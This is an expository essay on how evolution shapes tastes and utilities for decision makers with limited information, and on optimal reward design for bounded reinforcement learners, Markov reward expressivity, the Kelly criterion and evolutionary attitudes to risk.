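Their first proposition identifies the best *y* for a given φ. A small increase in *y* changes the decision only of an animal that was almost indifferent, which means one whose estimate δ is close to −*y*. If accepting is on average the better choice in those cases, the increase raises the probability of success. If rejecting is better, a decrease does. At the best *y* neither change helps, so

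E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0.

The animal should be indifferent exactly when an ideal reasoner who knew only the animal's estimate would be. The proposition assumes that the true advantage of accepting does not fall, on average, as the estimated advantage rises. Success then has a single peak as *y* varies, and selection can reach it through small changes in how much the animal likes the food.

As in Rayo and Robson's model, the best taste does not measure how good an action is for reproduction. More surprisingly, it also does not correct the animal's average error. Suppose the true advantage, averaged over all cases with a given estimate δ, is *a* + *b*δ, with *a* and *b* positive. The condition then gives *y* = *a*/*b*.

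Suppose *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.5, and the animal's estimate averages 0.6. The true advantage then averages 0.4, so the animal overrates the option by 0.2 on average. The best *y* is still +0.2, because the animal is too pessimistic near the point of indifference. When it estimates the advantage at −0.2, the true average is zero. A *y* of −0.2 would correct the average error, but it would make the animal refuse options with estimates between −0.2 and 0.2, all of which are worth accepting on average. The animal's large overestimates do no harm because they concern options it would accept anyway.

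The ratio *a*/*b* also rises as *b* falls, so tastes should be strongest where an animal's judgement is least informative. If *a* stays at 0.1 and *b* falls to 0.1, *y* becomes 1, and the animal accepts almost regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can will their eyes to stay open for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely to have good evidence that holding them open longer would be wise.

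A taste can be useful even when the animal is right on average about both alternatives. In another example, *q* is always 1/4, and the signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1/2, which also averages 1/4. The animal observes *p* exactly, and *p* averages 1/4 too, but low values are much more common than high ones. When the animal is indifferent, *p* is below 1/2, and it averages only about 0.18 in those cases. Accepting is then the worse choice on average, so selection favours a mild dislike of the option, with *y* at about −0.06.

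### What a taste can and cannot repair

Their most instructive example can be solved completely. The value *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The value *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it, *r*, is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of everything else. The animal takes both signals at face value, so φ(*s*) = *s*. An ideal reasoner would ignore *r* and accept whenever *p* exceeds 1/3.

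Without a taste, the animal accepts whenever *p* is greater than *r*, which happens with probability *p*. Its chance of success is 1/3 plus the average of *p*(*p* − 1/3), or 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.500. An animal that always accepted would succeed just as often, since *p* averages one half. The worthless signal therefore cancels the whole benefit of seeing *p*.

When the animal estimates the advantage of accepting at some negative number δ, *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 + δ, so its average is (1 + δ)/2. Subtracting 1/3 gives a true average advantage of 1/6 + δ/2, which is zero when δ is −1/3. The best taste is therefore *y* = 1/3.

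With this taste, the animal accepts the option whenever *r* is below *p* + 1/3. Wrong rejections fall from 4/18 to 1/18 of all cases, but wrong acceptances rise from 1/18 to 3/18, so total errors fall only from 5/18 to 4/18. The probability of success rises to 85/162 (about 0.525), which is still below the 5/9 (about 0.556) that an animal ignoring *r* would reach.

| Design | Probability of success | Share of the loss recovered |
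|---|---|---|
| Both signals at face value, no taste | 0.500 | none |
| Both signals at face value, *y* = 1/3 | 0.525 | 4/9 |
| Best shared φ with a taste to suit it | just under 0.549 | almost 8/9 |
| A separate reading of each signal, no taste | 0.556 | all |

The taste recovers less than half of the loss because it is the same on every occasion, whereas the error changes with *r*. When *r* is 0.9, the animal overrates rejection by more than a half, and when *r* is 0.1, it underrates rejection by almost a quarter. A fixed bonus for accepting reduces the first error but makes the second worse. Rayo and Robson's individual doesn't have this problem because she reads her own signal correctly.

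The third row of the table shows why selection wouldn't simply improve φ. As long as *y* is zero, changing φ has no effect, because every increasing rule gives the higher estimate to the higher signal. The animal therefore accepts whenever *s* exceeds *r*, and it succeeds half the time. Samuelson and Swinkels note that for some rules the best *y* is zero, but an animal with such a rule still scores only 0.500, and no taste can raise its score.

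A better φ is useful only with a taste. Suppose that φ rises steeply for signals up to 1/3 and is almost flat above that point, and that *y* is slightly larger than the small rise in the flat part. The animal then accepts whenever *p* is above 1/3, since no value of *r* can outweigh the taste. When *p* is below 1/3, almost all its errors occur when *r* is lower than *p*. Its success approaches 89/162, the limit for any shared rule. But this φ is designed for *q* = 1/3. An animal that meets many situations, each with its own *q*, must use the same φ in all of them, and under any given φ a taste of zero is best for only one value of *q*. Selection can more easily fit a separate taste to each situation.

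A shared rule does no harm if each signal value, such as 0.7, indicates the same average probability of success whether it concerns accepting or rejecting. Choosing the higher signal is then always right, so the best *y* is zero even if φ is very inaccurate. A taste therefore corrects for differences in reliability, and an animal whose estimates were all distorted in the same way would not need one.

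### Tastes that depend on the rejected option

The same reasoning explains why cashews are hard to resist on the table but easy to ignore in the pantry, and why a person may be content with a salad until a steak appears on the next table. Economists call such preferences *choice-set dependent*, because the utility of one option depends on which others are present.

Suppose an animal sometimes has a steak in front of it and at other times would have to hunt for one. Migration routes and hunting conditions change quickly, but the animal can observe them, so it is probably right when it judges a hunt too dangerous. The risk of famine is much more stable, and if the animal concludes that food is plentiful and the steak isn't worth the trouble, it may well be wrong. Selection should therefore give the animal's judgement more influence over hunting than over eating. A strong taste for steak would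 send it out on bad hunts, while a weak one would let it leave good food uneaten.

One solution is to attach a utility *z* to rejecting a steak that is physically present. Samuelson and Swinkels call an option *salient* if it stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to link a utility to it, as the sight and smell of a grilling steak do. If *z* is negative, leaving the steak makes the animal feel worse, so the effective push towards eating is *y* − *z*, while the push towards hunting is still *y*. By their second proposition, *z* should be zero only if a single value of the estimated advantage corresponds to a true average advantage of zero in both situations. That would be a coincidence, so selection will usually favour making utility depend to some extent on the rejected option.

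In a numerical example, rejecting leads to success half the time in both situations, and the signal about rejection is again a random number between 0 and 1. The animal sees *p* exactly. *p* is spread evenly between 1/8 and 1 for the hunt, and between 3/8 and 3/4 for the steak at hand. It averages 9/16 in both situations but varies more for the hunt, so knowing it is worth more there. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand. A taste *y* of 1/8 combined with a *z* of −1/4 produces both pushes. The following scores, computed here for illustration, assume that the two situations are equally common.

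| Design | Hunt | Steak at hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taste | 0.599 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
| Best single taste (*y* about 0.27) | 0.599 | 0.564 | 0.581 |
| *y* = 1/8 and *z* = −1/4 | 0.603 | 0.566 | 0.584 |
| Worthless signal ignored | 0.643 | 0.583 | 0.613 |

The single taste recovers about a fifth of the loss from the shared rule, and the more elaborate utility function recovers a little over a quarter. Most of the loss therefore remains even with choice-set dependence.

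This design leads to conflicts of self-control. An animal that refuses the steak at hand loses utility equal to a quarter of what success is worth. It would therefore give up some utility to avoid being near the steak, even if it were certain to refuse. Similarly, people who keep to a diet without difficulty may still prefer to stay out of steakhouses. Economists usually explain weak will by present bias, an extra weight on immediate rewards, but this doesn't explain why someone would avoid a temptation they expect to resist. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that present bias may serve a similar purpose to this design. The pleasure of eating comes at once and its consequences come later, so an extra weight on the present strengthens the taste relative to the animal's beliefs. The bias has less effect in a hunt, where most of the rewards lie in the future.

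### Decision utility and experienced utility

In the temptation model, tastes compensate for a limit on beliefs, but beliefs can also compensate for a limit on tastes. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, describe an individual whose utilities are limited and who does best with a false belief about her own future feelings. They begin with the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people expect to be much happier in California, mainly because of its weather, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. The *decision utility* that guides a choice thus differs from the *experienced utility* that follows it.

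In the model, utility has upper and lower bounds because it depends on physical processes in the brain, and the individual cannot reliably distinguish two utilities that are very close together. Either constraint alone would be harmless, because selection could compress the scale of utilities to fit the bounds or stretch it until every difference was noticeable. Under both constraints, making utility rise more steeply over some outcomes leaves less room for it to rise over others. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1, that the individual notices only differences above 0.01, and that fitness may turn out anywhere between 0 and 100. If utility rises evenly over this range, she cannot distinguish outcomes less than one unit apart. If she later learns that her fitness will lie between 60 and 70, rescaling utility to cover only that range would let her notice differences above a tenth of a unit.

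Robson and Samuelson give the individual two choices. The first, *x*₁, leads to a first-period fitness *z*₁ that depends partly on luck. Some of *z*₁ carries over, so total fitness is (1 + γ)*z*₁ plus a gain that depends on both choices and more luck. Selection can give her one utility function for the first choice and another, which may depend on *z*₁, for the second. As the errors of discrimination become very small, the best function in each period approaches a single step, with utility 0 below a threshold of total fitness and 1 above it. Her expected utility is then the probability of crossing the threshold, which changes smoothly with her choice because of luck. The best threshold is the total fitness she would reach on average by choosing well.

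In the second period, this threshold moves with *z*₁, so a person whose first choice turned out well has to do better to feel equally satisfied. Even if she makes the best choice in both periods, she crosses the second threshold only half the time, whether she was lucky or unlucky in the first. But when she chose *x*₁, she judged the future by the first threshold and expected a good result to make her happy.

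An individual who foresaw the adjustment to her utility function would choose badly. Suppose an investment *x*₁ between 0 and 1 reduces first-period fitness by *x*₁² and raises second-period fitness by 8*x*₁(*x*₂ − *x*₂²). With the best second choice, *x*₂ = 1/2, the second-period gain is 2*x*₁. If γ = 1, expected total fitness is 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₁², which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at *x*₁ = 1/2. An individual who does not anticipate the adjustment invests that amount. One who does anticipate it knows that the threshold will fall to compensate for any first-period loss, so she ignores the loss and invests the maximum of 1. Her expected total fitness is then zero, the same as if she had invested nothing.

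The utilities are all-or-nothing because the model is simple. If the individual also knows something about current conditions that selection cannot respond to, such as whether the harvest was good, the best utility function can have many steps and become almost smooth. In a special case that Robson and Samuelson solve, the height of each step is proportional to the square root of the probability of the corresponding condition. Utility is therefore most sensitive in the circumstances an individual is most likely to meet.

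Some psychologists conclude that people would decide better if they relied on accurate forecasts of their own satisfaction. In this model, doing so would lower their fitness. Robson and Samuelson add that nobody has a moral duty to maximise fitness, but they see no reason to treat experienced utility as the right measure of welfare either.

### How much the restriction assumes

Both models assume the limits that produce their results. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that a single rule for every signal is unrealistic, and argue only that information processing must be coarse compared with the variety of situations an animal meets. That weaker claim is plausible, and it is enough for the general argument because some signals will still share a rule that does not suit them all. It does not establish how large the resulting errors are, or how strong the tastes that correct them should be.

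The model also excludes learning, because the animal makes only one decision. In the example with *q* = 1/3, an animal that made the same choice every day could notice that *r* predicted nothing and stop attending to it. This restriction is most convincing where feedback is rare or comes too late, as in an illustration about fear by Samuelson and Swinkels. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and that otherwise the traveller notices nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing once, but nearly everyone who eats one learns to stop. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and has about a 63% chance of dying within a thousand crossings. An inborn fear that ignores reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes, and people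 do seem to fear snakes more than mushrooms.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities fill the gap between an animal's predictions and the real chances of success, but object that predictions evolve too. They also think it absurd to suppose that evolution would make no use of memory. However, a signal in the model can stand for any information the animal has, including what it remembers. Their first objection is more serious, because an animal that always overestimated the benefit of eating by 1/3 would behave exactly like one that valued eating itself at 1/3. The single φ rules out even this crude adjustment of belief, and the argument that detailed knowledge is hard to build into a brain does not obviously apply to a general optimism about food.

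Korb and Brumley tested their view in a simulated population in which each agent inherited a taste for one of two actions and estimates of its chances of reproducing through each. They varied when tastes and estimates began to evolve. When the initial estimates undervalued the action and could not change, the average taste for it rose to 0.88 after 501 steps. When both could evolve from the start, it reached only 0.63. Selection seems to rely less on tastes when it can also change beliefs. However, the agents received no signals, so their estimates were constants that worked like tastes. The simulation supports the objection that the two can substitute for each other, but it cannot show whether selection would produce a separate reading for each kind of evidence.

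Samuelson and Swinkels say that, other things being equal, an action with a large expected benefit will tend to have a large utility, which is why the urge to flee from dangerous animals is so strong. They deny only that the benefit alone determines the utility. In a further criticism, Korb and Brumley wrongly attribute to them the thesis that utilities are unrelated to fitness, and refute it with simulations in which the correlation between the two is slightly positive or slightly negative, depending on the direction of the error in the estimates.

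The harder problem is that the temptation model can fit almost any pattern of tastes. If accepting is worse than rejecting on average, the numbers in the steak example can be reversed. The best *z* is then +1/4, and the animal enjoys resisting. Samuelson and Swinkels expect tastes to be stronger where information is poorer, but they also construct a case in which only the better-informed decision needs a correction. Observing that people feel tempted therefore does little to confirm the theory.

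Samuelson (2004) himself warned that without some discipline such models can rationalise anything. His lecture, *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, listed the work on temptation among its examples. He hoped that evolutionary reasoning would supply the discipline, but asked "Are there things we cannot justify?" and left the question open. In his critique of Robson, Vromen argues that a convincing evolutionary scenario must specify the problem, the alternatives available, their capacities and the criterion of selection. The temptation model specifies the criterion precisely but assumes the alternatives and their capacities, since nobody has established which updating rules were available to human ancestors.

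The theory would be easier to test if researchers could measure the reliability of people's judgement separately from their tastes and check whether the two vary together as the theory requires. The model of decision and experienced utility already makes one prediction that goes beyond the facts it was meant to explain. Robson and Samuelson predict that people trained to anticipate their experienced utility will seem more patient, because they will give less weight to present costs and pleasures that they expect to get used to. If such training made people less willing to invest in the future, that would count against the model.

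## Choosing rewards for limited reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, researchers can test how an agent's limits affect which goal it should pursue. They set the limits, choose the goal and measure how well the agent does.

At each step, a reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent tries to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps a table that estimates the discounted total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. The agent eventually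 learns the best policy if it keeps trying every action and the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. An environment whose states have this property is a *Markov decision process*.

### The optimal reward problem

The reward usually does two jobs, because it guides the agent's learning and is also the designer's measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They took the agent's learning method as given and asked which reward function would lead it to do best on the designer's measure:

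*r*\* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)].

Here *h* is the history of an agent that spends its life in a randomly chosen environment and learns from the reward function *r*. *F* is the designer's score, called fitness, and the average is over environments and over chance events within each life. The candidates for *r* include rewards that reproduce fitness, so the optimal reward cannot do worse than these. The experiments tested whether it does better and examined what it looks like.

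The first experiment used a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between lives but stayed the same within each life, which lasted 75,000 steps. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step and earned one point of fitness. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst.

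The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, with large positive rewards for the brief moments after eating. The difference of 0.04 is a penalty for thirst, even though thirst does not enter the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions made relieving thirst so rewarding that the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

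In the second experiment, two of the corners held boxes. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Open boxes closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, however, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent spent the first half of its life learning to find and open boxes. When food appeared, it began eating at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward started to learn only then. It also tended to wait beside one box, whereas the other agent went back and forth between the two, which yields more food because the walk usually takes less time than a box takes to close.

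Some of the differences between rewards came from their effect on the agent's starting beliefs. Singh and colleagues compared fitness-based rewards that gave hungry states zero with others that gave them a small negative number. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so it makes no difference to a perfect planner, but it mattered a great deal for these agents. Their value tables started close to zero, so with a small penalty at each step, any action they tried soon looked worse than the ones they had not tried, and they went on to explore those. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward has exactly the same effect on behaviour as adding 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1, to every starting entry in the table, so the designer could have produced the same exploration by starting the agent with optimistic values instead.

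More experience would eventually have made up for the wrong reward in these grids, at least while the rules stayed the same. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave an agent a limitation that experience could not remove. A bird searches for a worm at the ends of three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can see it only from the same square. The bird learns a model of its environment and plans perfectly with it, but the model treats the current observation as the complete state. It therefore predicts food where the bird has found food before, even though each new worm appears in a different corridor from the last.

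Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms, while a bird that moved at random caught 60.5. The best reward function added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and weighted this bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The bird caught 408.7 worms with this reward function. Its predictions were as wrong as before, but it now searched the corridors systematically.

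The comparison somewhat overstates what changing the goal can achieve. The bonus depends on how long ago the bird last took each action, which the bird's state description does not include. The reward function therefore gave the bird information about its past actions as well as a goal, much as an evolved taste can carry ancestral information that the individual lacks.

### How the benefit changes with the limit

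Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the limitation by changing how many steps ahead the bird could plan. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm. In this environment, a bird never needs to look more than eight steps ahead. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a bonus for novelty.

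At a planning depth of 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward was. At depth 8 or more, a reward only for eating was optimal. At depths in between, the separate internal reward helped greatly, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with a reward only for eating.

A smaller, invented example shows the same pattern. An agent can turn left and collect 1 point at once, or turn right and, two times out of three, collect 3 points one step later. An agent that plans two steps ahead can tell whether the 3 points are there. The designer can add a bonus of 2 points for turning right, but cannot make the bonus depend on whether the 3 points are there.

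| Steps planned | Average score with the designer's own reward | Average score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

The agent that plans one step ahead always turns left without the bonus and always turns right with it. Turning right is better on average. The agent that plans two steps ahead does worse with the bonus, because it turns right even when it can see that nothing is there. A designer who improves an agent's planning may therefore need to change its reward too.

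Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward separate from the designer's own. If the agent also has the right beliefs, this follows for the same reason as in the evolutionary models. Such an agent already adopts the best policy its observations allow when it is given the designer's reward.

Even with unlimited planning, an agent needs the right beliefs to do well. In a longer run of the hidden-worm experiment, with no limit on planning depth, Sorg and colleagues recorded 0.0000086 worms per step with the reward based on eating and 0.0745 with the novelty bonus. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked, and used that record to plan, caught 0.1153 worms per step.

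Which reward works best depends on how the agent is limited. In another grid, the shortest route led through a dark room covering two squares that the agent's sensor could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalised actions whose results the agent had recently predicted badly, and gave a small bonus for unfamiliar ones so that the agent would build a model. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and caught 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the eating-only reward. The best possible rate for an agent that avoids the room was 0.0903.

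The same reward function also worked in a grid where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. It scored 0.0782 there, compared with 0.0806 for the reward function optimised for that grid and 0.0335 for rewarding only eating. A penalty for poor prediction may therefore suit many environments, but Sorg and colleagues called this evidence preliminary, and they had designed both grids themselves. They also tested the standard problem of swinging up a two-jointed arm by applying force at the middle joint. The agent learned faster when rewarded for the height of the tip than when given the usual penalty per time step, except when its representation of the arm was extremely coarse.

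Designers already used extra rewards to speed up learning. Singh and colleagues distinguish their rewards from *shaping rewards*, which are designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Adding shaping rewards is equivalent to changing the starting values in the agent's table, so their influence fades as the agent learns. They can help an agent that is short of time, but not the bird that cannot see the worm, because the bird needs a permanent reason to keep searching.

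Finding a good reward function takes a lot of computation. The first experiments tried every candidate on a coarse list, which is feasible only in very small problems. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward in small steps during the agent's life, using knowledge of how the agent works. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a method that evolves reward functions as small programs, and identifies varied environments, changing environments and short lives as the situations where the search is most likely to be worthwhile. A later paper, *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, extends this line of work but still describes computing the optimal reward as a big challenge.

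### What a reward cannot express

Some tasks have no suitable reward function, so a search for one must fail. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied *Markov rewards*, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward function then expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal under it and no others are.

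Suppose a robot patrols a building with a north wing and a south wing. It may keep to the left or the right of the corridors, but it must keep to the same side in both wings. The state is the wing, and the actions are left and right. Of the four policies, only "always left" and "always right" are acceptable.

Assume that some Markov reward *R* makes both of these optimal, and that the robot visits both wings under each. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from state *s*. An optimal policy must choose, in every state it visits, an action that maximises

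*R*(*s*,*a*) + γ E[*V*(*s′*)],

where *s′* is the next state. Since "always left" is optimal, left achieves the maximum in both wings. Since "always right" is optimal, so does right. Both actions are therefore optimal in each wing, and a robot that keeps left in the north and right in the south is also following an optimal policy. No Markov reward can make the two acceptable policies optimal without making the mixed ones optimal too.

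Letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other does not help if both must still beat the mixed ones. If "always right" is not optimal, then changing its action in one particular wing produces a mixed policy that scores at least as high, when it should have scored lower.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. They also mention an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. To find out how common such cases are, they generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less similar to each other.

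A designer can find out in advance whether any choice of rewards makes the acceptable policies better than the others. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. The total is therefore linear in the rewards, and each requirement that one policy have a higher total than another is a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues show that an algorithm can solve these inequalities, or establish that they have no solution, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The algorithm only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state.

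The obstacle is less serious if the designer does not mind which side the robot chooses. She can reward keeping left in both wings, which makes "always left" the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms that a suitable Markov reward exists for any single policy that picks one definite action in each state. The designer can therefore set the side in each wing, but she cannot make the two sides match while letting the robot choose between left and right. She might want to allow that choice if the robot will learn which side is less crowded. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that learning rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

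The designer can remove the obstacle by adding memory, so that the state also records which side the robot last kept to. There are then four states instead of two, and the designer can give 1 point whenever the robot keeps to the same side as before. This reward is Markov on the larger set of states. An optimal robot can choose either side at first but must never switch afterwards.

Another solution is to attach the memory to the reward. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks events and changes the reward accordingly. A third solution is to score a policy by a nonlinear function of its expected total reward. Suppose the robot spends equal time in both wings and earns 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right. The two acceptable policies then have the highest and lowest possible totals, and both mixed policies have totals halfway between. Scoring each policy by its total's distance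 from the halfway point therefore ranks the acceptable policies above the mixed ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines and nonlinear scores of this kind can each produce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can.

These methods have drawbacks. A nonlinear score requires a different learning algorithm. Rewards that depend on the whole history quickly become unmanageable, since there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 choices between left and right. The robot needs only one extra bit, but its designer has to know which bit to add.

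Skalse and Abate identify three broader kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. One is a task with several objectives. A single Markov reward can rank policies correctly for such a task only if the designer combines the objectives as a weighted sum. It cannot, for example, express the goal of doing as well as possible on whichever objective is served worst.

They find a similar limit for aversion to risk. A designer may prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. But if γ is at least 0.5, any Markov reward that ranks all conceivable histories in the same order as the original must give totals equal to a positive multiple of the original totals plus a constant, so no such reward can reproduce the logarithm. Whether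 a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already accumulated, which the state might not record.

The third kind concerns what the agent could do, as in the instruction that it should always be *able* to return to its starting point. In any one environment, a designer with a complete map could penalise the states from which the agent cannot return, but no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment. This matters for the optimal reward problem, where one reward function has to serve a range of environments.

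Abel and colleagues also found a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. In their example, the agent must press one button in one room and another button in a second room, and the effects of the buttons are reversed between the two environments. A reward for pressing the correct button would work in both environments. They suspected that similar cases exist for rewards on states and actions. The instruction about returning confirms this, at least for tasks that require a complete ranking of policies.

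### Choosing the whole program

A designer can choose other parts of an agent besides its reward. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) considers a designer who has a particular machine and can choose any program that runs on it. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for that machine has a higher expected score in the given environments. Calculation time affects the score because the environment may change while the machine is still calculating.

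An agent that learns from a reward is a program, so choosing its reward can never do better than choosing the best program for the same machine. The difference is considerable in the hidden-worm corridors. One program sends the bird to the nearest corridor end that it has not checked since its last meal. Neighbouring ends are five moves apart, the two outer ones are six apart, and eating takes one step, so the bird needs an average of 8⅔ steps per worm, or about 0.115 worms per step. This matches the rate of the agent with full memory and unlimited planning, yet the program needs only a few bits of memory. A learner using the best reward function that Sorg and colleagues found reached 0.0745.

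But whoever writes this program has to know the layout of the corridors. The bird with the novelty bonus learned the layout for itself, and the same bonus could help it in a different maze. A reward function is useful when the designer knows what kind of behaviour helps but not the details of the agent's environment.

Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable and that one can construct programs that provably have it, at least for some kinds of machine and task. They also proposed it as a definition of artificial intelligence, a claim which "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Since the exact best program can depend on small details of the machine, they introduced a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently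 complex problems.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) treats bounded optimality as part of the theory of agents with a limited computation budget. It points out that even an environment with a short description can take a great deal of work to predict, so accurate beliefs alone do not make an agent competent. It measures how much help an agent needs by the length of the shortest additional input that lets the agent reach a required level of performance within its budget. A larger budget never makes this input longer. A well-chosen reward function can serve as such an input, and the bird that could see the worm no longer needed one once it could plan eight steps ahead.

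## Selection by compound growth in populations and markets

The evolutionary models described so far score an animal by its expected number of offspring, and the reward designers scored a learner by its average performance. Averages are the right measure when the results of each round are added together. But populations and fortunes grow by multiplication, because offspring have offspring of their own and traders reinvest what they earn. Over many rounds, the option with the highest average can therefore lose to one with a lower average, and this affects which choice rules, beliefs and degrees of patience selection favours.

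### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She always bets the same fraction *f* of her wealth on heads. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *T* tosses with *W* wins her wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + *f*)ᵂ (1 − *f*)ᵀ⁻ᵂ.

Taking the (natural) logarithm turns this product into a sum. Dividing by *T* gives her growth rate per toss, and because *W*/*T* approaches 0.6 over a long run, the rate approaches

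0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*).

A gambler with a higher value of this expression almost certainly ends up richer than one with a lower value, and the ratio of their fortunes grows without limit. The expression is largest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2.

| Fraction bet | Average wealth multiplies per toss by | Typical wealth multiplies per toss by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
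| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |

A gambler who bets half her wealth on each toss and wins the expected 60 out of 100 ends with only about 3% of what she started with. The average wealth after 100 tosses is still nearly 14,000 times the starting amount, because a few extraordinary winning streaks raise it.

With several possible outcomes, the gambler can divide her whole wealth among them. Let ρₛ be the true probability of outcome *s*, αₛ the share of her wealth that she puts on it, and *q*ₛ the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it occurs. Her wealth then multiplies by αₛ/*q*ₛ, and her growth rate is

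Σₛ ρₛ log αₛ − Σₛ ρₛ log *q*ₛ.

She cannot affect the second sum, and the first is largest when αₛ = ρₛ for every outcome. She should therefore bet in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the prices are. (In the coin example, she would put 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The bet on tails cancels an equal amount on heads, leaving a net bet of 20% on heads.) This is the *Kelly criterion*. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts that Kelly published it in 1956 and Breiman developed it further in 1961. A gambler who follows it behaves as if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth, but she need not have that utility function, because the logarithm comes from the arithmetic of growth.

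### Shared and individual risk

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, studied which attitude to risk makes a type of animal multiply fastest. Suppose every member of one type takes a gamble that yields 1 or 4 offspring with equal probability, while every member of another type always has 2.2. If the gambles are independent, about half of a large population of gamblers has 1 offspring and half has 4, so the gambling type multiplies by 2.5 in each generation and outgrows the cautious one. But if a shared event decides the outcome for all the gamblers, as when a drought affects a whole region, their type multiplies by 1 in a bad generation and by 4 in a good one. A bad generation and a good one together multiply it by 4, which is equivalent to 2 per generation, so the cautious type grows faster.

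If the two types start in equal numbers, gamblers with separate coins outnumber the cautious type by about 13 to 1 after 20 generations. If the gamblers share a coin and there are as many good generations as bad, the cautious type outnumbers them by nearly 7 to 1. With luck, gamblers who share a coin can still be ahead for a long time. They have a 25% chance of being ahead after 20 generations and about a 10% chance after 100.

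The individual gambler has the same chances of 1 or 4 offspring in both cases. Expected utility theory evaluates a gamble by the person's own outcomes and their probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the two. Robson showed that in a fixed environment, selection favours the type that maximises expected offspring, which yields expected utility theory. In a random environment, it favours a type that is less averse to individual (*idiosyncratic*) risk than to shared (*aggregate*) risk. This type may even choose a separate gamble on 1 or 4 offspring over a shared gamble on 1.2 or 4.4. The shared gamble gives the individual more offspring in each outcome, but the type grows by a factor of only 2.3 per generation instead of 2.5. Selection can therefore act on the choice rule as well as on the utilities that the rule combines.

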